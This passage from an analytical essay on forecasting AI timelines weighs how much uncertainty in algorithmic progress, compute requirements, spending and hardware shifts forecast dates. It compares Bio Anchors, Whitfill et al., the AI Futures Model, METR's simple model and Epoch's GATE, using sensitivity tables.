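Costa found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the models themselves, but METR time horizons for none of them. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had time horizons, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Because developers choose what to disclose, the missing figures are not a random sample, and a forecaster can't simply fill them in from the systems that have them. A trend line through the seven systems with both figures would not show whether compute, algorithms, data or longer reasoning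 had produced the gains.

The capability records also have a weakness, because most of them come from one source. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted, 52 are METR time horizons, which all share the same tasks and methods. METR has revised its task set, and for the seven models that Costa could compare on both versions, each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who switches from the old version to the new one without adjusting will see faster progress, and may credit it to better algorithms.

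Costa's sample leaves out some AI models, and other measures of capability cover more. Ho and colleagues, for example, put 179 models on one scale. But separating the contributions of algorithms and compute on that scale still requires a compute figure for each model, and reliable figures hardly ever exist for the newest closed models. Anthropic's December disclosure doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't name the models it covers, so nobody can match it to a particular model's time horizon.

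## How much weight should each input get in a forecast today?

Forecasters can't divide past errors exactly between the inputs, but they still have to decide which inputs to study most closely and how wide a range to give each one. One way is to weight each input by how many years the forecast date moves when that input goes from the low end to the high end of its plausible range and the others stay fixed. The weight is large when the input is very uncertain, when the date responds strongly to it, or both.

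### Years per input

The arithmetic is distance divided by speed. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used it for a first rough estimate before running his full model. His four-OOM gap between AI doing 20% of cognitive tasks and AI doing all of them takes eight years to cross at 0.5 OOM a year. With the three inputs written out, the formula is:

> years = gap in OOMs ÷ (OOMs a year from spending + hardware + algorithms)

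Alexander counted twelve OOMs between the largest models of 2020 and human-level AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI's abilities and risks, puts algorithmic progress at twofold to sixfold a year. If training compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOM, crossing the gap takes 14 years at the twofold rate and nine at the sixfold rate. At the threefold rate that Epoch AI measured for pretraining, it takes 11.6 years.

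Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of the 3.6, leaving 2.4 for spending if longer runs count as spending. Crox's range for hardware improvement was 35% to 60% a year. With threefold algorithmic progress, the forecast is 12.1 years at the low end of that range and 11.3 at the high end, a difference of less than a year.

Spending has a wider range. Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs gives a past growth rate of 0.5 OOM a year, which results in a forecast of 10.4 years, and a future rate of 0.2 OOM a year, which results in 14.1 years. Even the past growth rate of compute depends on which systems a researcher counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives 3.3-fold if the data include two of DeepMind's Go programs, which used most of their compute to play games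 against themselves. The dates forecast from these two rates are almost two years apart.

At these growth rates, each order of magnitude added to the requirement adds just under a year to the forecast. Crox and Davidson disagreed by nearly four orders of magnitude, so a range of two on either side of the estimate is reasonable.

| Input | Plausible range | Years to cross twelve OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
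| Algorithmic efficiency | 2× to 6× a year | 14.0 to 9.0 | 5.0 years |
| Compute requirement | 100 times lower to 100 times higher | 9.7 to 13.5 | 3.9 years |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.6× to 3.2× a year | 14.1 to 10.4 | 3.7 years |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.35× to 1.6× a year | 12.1 to 11.3 | 0.8 years |

The order of the inputs depends on how wide their ranges are. Someone who takes all three of Cotra's neural-network anchors seriously has a range of seven OOMs for the compute requirement, which moves the forecast date by almost seven years and puts the requirement first. Hardware comes last only because people know its growth rate fairly well. An OOM of cheaper chips brings the date forward exactly as much as an OOM of better algorithms.

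Uncertainty about growth also delays a forecast more than it advances it. The midpoint between twofold and sixfold on a logarithmic scale is about 3.5-fold, which gives 11 years. Slowing algorithms to twofold adds three years, while speeding them up to sixfold subtracts only two. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the long tail of late dates also arises because compute and staff grow more slowly in the later years of its model.

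### When one input feeds another

The table changes one input at a time, which real labs can't do. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a lab that gets fewer chips will also improve its algorithms more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what follows if this link is as strong as possible.

They start by assuming that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. For algorithms they use a standard equation from the economics of research:

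> growth in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that goes into experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the research compute budget, both terms of effective compute grow at rates proportional to the budget's growth rate. The time horizon does too, so halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

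Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, a model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model with an 80% chance arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

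These delays rest on several assumptions, the largest being that only experiment compute limits research. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without more chips. The model also assumes that the relation between compute and time horizon will keep the shape it had from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues tested that shape on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, although the trend flattened for the largest models. Because they tested only two families, they reasonably call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

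The same assumption makes a large difference to the twelve-OOM example. Suppose the growth of all compute, for training and experiments, halves from 0.56 to 0.28 OOM a year.

| If compute growth halves | Algorithms, OOMs a year | Years to cross twelve OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| No change in compute growth | 0.48 | 11.6 |
| Algorithms don't depend on compute | 0.48 | 15.9 |
| Compute drives half of algorithmic progress | 0.36 | 18.9 |
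| Compute drives all of it | 0.24 | 23.2 |

A forecaster who treats the inputs as separate would expect a four-year delay. If Whitfill et al. are right, the delay would be almost twelve years. So the weight of compute in the first table is a minimum, and some of the weight given to algorithms belongs to the chips researchers use to find them.

Evidence from the last year weakens the strict version. Time horizons have gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6, so under that version research compute should be growing almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's spending on compute shows no such jump, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Perhaps reinforcement learning changed how much a given amount of compute lengthens the horizon, or perhaps labour, including AI's own, now matters as well. In an appendix,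 Whitfill and his co-authors add researchers to their equation. A slowdown in compute alone then has a smaller effect, but if labour slows at the same rate, the original result returns. AI labour might well slow too, since it runs on the same chips.

Total research compute is also a better guide than spending on the largest run, which uses only a small share of a lab's chips. A lab that moves chips from experiments to a bigger run gains in one term of the formula and loses in another.

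Estimates of the inputs are also linked, since overestimating growth in training compute means underestimating algorithmic progress. This error hardly affects the date while both keep growing. Combined growth of 10.7-fold a year covers twelve OOMs in 11.7 years, whether compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms 3.0-fold or compute grows 1.6-fold and algorithms 6.7-fold. But if compute stopped growing and algorithms somehow kept their pace, covering twelve OOMs would take 25 years under the first split and about 14.5 under the second. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a weak reason to change a date, but a good reason to reconsider how much a halt in training compute growth would delay it.

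### One number or a range?

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn criticized Bio Anchors for using single paths instead of probability distributions that change over time.

His own version of the model shows how much the values mattered. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with every two to 3.5 years in his summary of Cotra. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's FLOP per second, where she had assumed ten times as much, and he gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. The median moved from about 2052 to 2036. His only change that pushed the date later was to expect slower hardware progress. He later decided that this change was wrong, because he had relied on figures for 32-bit arithmetic and AI chips mostly use shorter numbers.

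But he kept single values for both growth rates. To compensate, he widened his personal forecast by hand, which gave a median of 2041 and a one-in-four chance of a date after 2058. By December 2023 he thought even his most aggressive version, with a median of 2032, had been too slow.

Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that if Cotra had used distributions, she could have run a formal sensitivity analysis and found that algorithmic progress was a crucial term. A rough version can start from her long-run forecast, in which spending, hardware and algorithms each add about 0.12 OOM a year, so twelve OOMs take 33 years. Replacing her algorithmic halving time with the shorter 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured gives about 26 years. Using the slower hardware trend of 2008 to 2018 instead gives 37. Her judgment about algorithms therefore changed the forecast by about twice as many years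 as her judgment about hardware, and she could have known this in 2020. Sarma and colleagues now ask for transparent sensitivity analyses of every influential model.

A distribution would not have corrected the forecast, though. If Cotra had drawn the halving time at random from between two and three years, even the fastest draw would have implied only 0.15 OOM a year, a third of the rate that Epoch AI later measured. The tournament's superforecasters did give ranges, and even the top of their range for spending was far too low. Ranges help only if they are wide enough to contain the true value, and forecasters whose central estimate is wrong often set the ends of the range wrong too.

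The second half of Hobbhahn's complaint, that the distributions should change over time, is harder to satisfy. A model that draws a growth rate at random and then holds it for thirty years would have missed the change in pace in 2024, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and the further change after AI began to speed up research.

### What current models do

The main models of 2025 and 2026 have mostly stopped using the brain to set the compute requirement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets it by extrapolating METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that would let AI replace a company's programmers. The group then runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. It says that only some of these parameters come from data and the rest are guesses.

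The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the extrapolation. Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less effective compute than the last. When he replaced this with a constant rate of doubling and changed nothing else, the model's date for the automated coder was five years later, in 2034. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that the parameter behind this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049, a 21-year shift that is far larger than any produced by the ranges in the tables above.

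The structure of the model also mattered. The AI Futures Project's older model, used for AI 2027, predicted a superhuman coder about five years earlier than its new model did. Properly accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, together with a smaller speed-up from early AI, explains about two of those years. New parameter values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the addition of experiment compute explain about one year each. The AI Futures Project says these modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. A sensitivity analysis of the old model could not have shown the effect of experiment compute, because that model didn't include it.

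In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement, coding speed-up and revenue, and each author weighted the three methods. They trust coding speed-up most. For the simple version of that method, Kokotajlo chose a current speed-up of 2×, a speed-up of 20× for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1×. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

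| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04×, his rough lower bound | 45 |
| Speed-up today is 4×, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months | 15 |
| Automated coder needs 32× | 25 |

Today's speed-up has by far the largest weight, more than two and a half years. A lab could also measure it now with a good experiment, unlike the growth rate or the final requirement. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the methods share the rest of the model and the group concedes that its members may have leaned towards numbers that fit their existing views.

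Kwa built his model to avoid time horizons. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Research output depends on labour and compute, and people do only the tasks that AI can't yet do. The share of AI research that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. The two parameters that delay this the most are how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate the next slice of work. Whether labour or compute matters more in research makes little difference, because both grow quickly in his model.

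That last finding is somewhat suspect because Kwa's analysis can't show the effect of a different compute path. He draws most of his parameters at random, but he has compute grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Lifland and colleagues also feed compute into their model as a series, which they had not updated since December 2025. Both models give wide ranges to almost everything else but, much like Bio Anchors, use a compute path that the modeller chooses in advance.

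Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, calculates spending rather than having users set it. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest in chips and research to maximize people's consumption over time, so spending rises if automation pays well. Users set the other values themselves, one at a time. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute automation will need, which tends to lower investment. The model leaves out data as an input and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, describes algorithmic progress with a single number that can't vary with the size of the training run. Its median settings give 2034 for human-level AI, according to the AI Futures Project.

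| Model | Compute requirement | Algorithms | Spending and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | distribution from six anchors | fixed path for each anchor | fixed paths |
| Takeoff Speeds model, 2023 | distribution | respond to research effort, with random parameters | respond to investment, with random parameters |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 | extrapolated from speed-up, revenue and time horizon | respond to labour and experiment compute, with random parameters | input series |
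| METR's simple model, 2026 | random parameters for the share of research automated | respond to labour and compute, with random parameters | one path |
| GATE, 2025 | user's choice, with optional uncertainty | respond to investment | the planner's choice |
| Time-horizon trend | a chosen task length | no separate term | no separate term |

Extrapolating time horizons uses no explicit inputs, but it assumes that the combined growth of all the inputs stays the same. Whitfill and his co-authors set out to fix this weakness.

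Drawing parameters at random also causes problems. Davidson's best guesses gave five years for crossing his four-OOM gap, but the median of his random runs was three. One reason is that a low requirement leaves no room for a wide gap below it, so the random runs had narrower gaps on average than his best guess. Drawing the inputs independently would allow impossible combinations. Some ranges also come from little more than opinion. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses an estimate of how slowly people learn to tell a model's writing from a person's, and Epoch AI set the range by polling its own staff. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents 10,000 random runs of Davidson's model, describes its own analysis of which parameters matter as superficial.

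### Should past errors set the weights?

Past errors are the most direct evidence of how well people judge each input, so they are the obvious basis for choosing its range. Cotra's growth rate for hardware was off by about 0.05 OOM a year and her rate for algorithms by about 0.33. If a new forecaster could be off by as much in either direction, uncertainty about hardware accounts for about one year in the twelve-OOM example and uncertainty about algorithms for more than eight. Using past errors also corrects for overconfidence, since forecasters have repeatedly chosen ranges that were too narrow.

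But only three long-range forecasts state their inputs clearly enough to score, and they aren't independent, because all three dates depend on Cotra's distribution of requirements. They also cover the same few years, in which AI went from a research subject to a huge industry, so errors that look systematic could come from a single surprise that affected all three. The requirement, which may have caused the largest error, has no score.

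Forecasters have also learned from these errors. They no longer use image classifiers to estimate the progress of language models, so Cotra's mistake about algorithms is unlikely to recur in that form. But people who correct for one mistake can easily make the opposite one, as the AI Futures Project did when it lowered its estimate of how much AI helps with research.

The next big forecasting error could easily be about compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training runs would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if the trend of fivefold annual growth continued, but cites forecasts that they could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. That gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude is worth more than a year of progress, even before counting the effect on algorithms. The report warns that companies may cut investment sharply if it doesn't produce enough revenue.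 Voluntary limits on training, like the one behind Anthropic's postponed run, could also slow compute growth, and no forecaster has a track record of predicting them.

Past errors are most useful for setting the minimum width of a forecast's range, and much less useful for deciding where its middle should be. Forecasters need a good reason to give algorithmic progress a range narrower than the error people made last time, or to leave a sudden halt out of the range for spending.

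### Weights for two, five and twelve years

The weights also depend on how far away the target is, because errors in growth rates add up over time while an error in the requirement doesn't. Effective compute grows by roughly one OOM a year, so a target two OOMs away is about two years off. The table uses the same ranges as before and shows each input's share of the total movement, rounded to the nearest 5%.

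| Input | Target about 2 years away | About 5 years | About 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement, including where models stand today | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Spending | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hardware price-performance | 5% | 5% | 5% |

These shares are only as accurate as the ranges behind them, but the pattern is fairly robust. Bio Anchors forecast decades ahead, so errors in growth rates could make it badly wrong. For someone who now expects automated research within two years, growth rates matter little compared with how much real work current models can do and how much better they would have to be. Measuring today's speed-up properly, or testing models on ordinary office work, would improve such a forecast more than another study of chip prices. When the forecast target is itself a test score, the recent trend in scores is still the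 best guide over a single year.

Over about five years, algorithms and research compute together deserve at least half the weight, and it makes sense to forecast them jointly. The top of the twofold-to-sixfold range for yearly algorithmic progress may already be too low, because the range comes from a 2024 study, before AI began to speed up research. If AI doubles the pace of a threefold trend, algorithms improve ninefold a year, and the uncertainty about them amounts to 2.5 years over a gap of five orders of magnitude, instead of 2.1. A slowdown in compute around 2028 would fall within this period, so a forecast needs at least one scenario that includes it.

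The small weight on hardware is misleading for forecasts beyond ten years, because it holds only while spending keeps growing, and spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. The hardware range of 35% to 60% a year changes the forecast by less than a year today. It would then change the time to close the twelve-OOM gap by about two years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. If algorithms slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and his co-authors assume, closing the gap would take 50 years at the low end of the range and 32 at the high end, a difference of 18 years.
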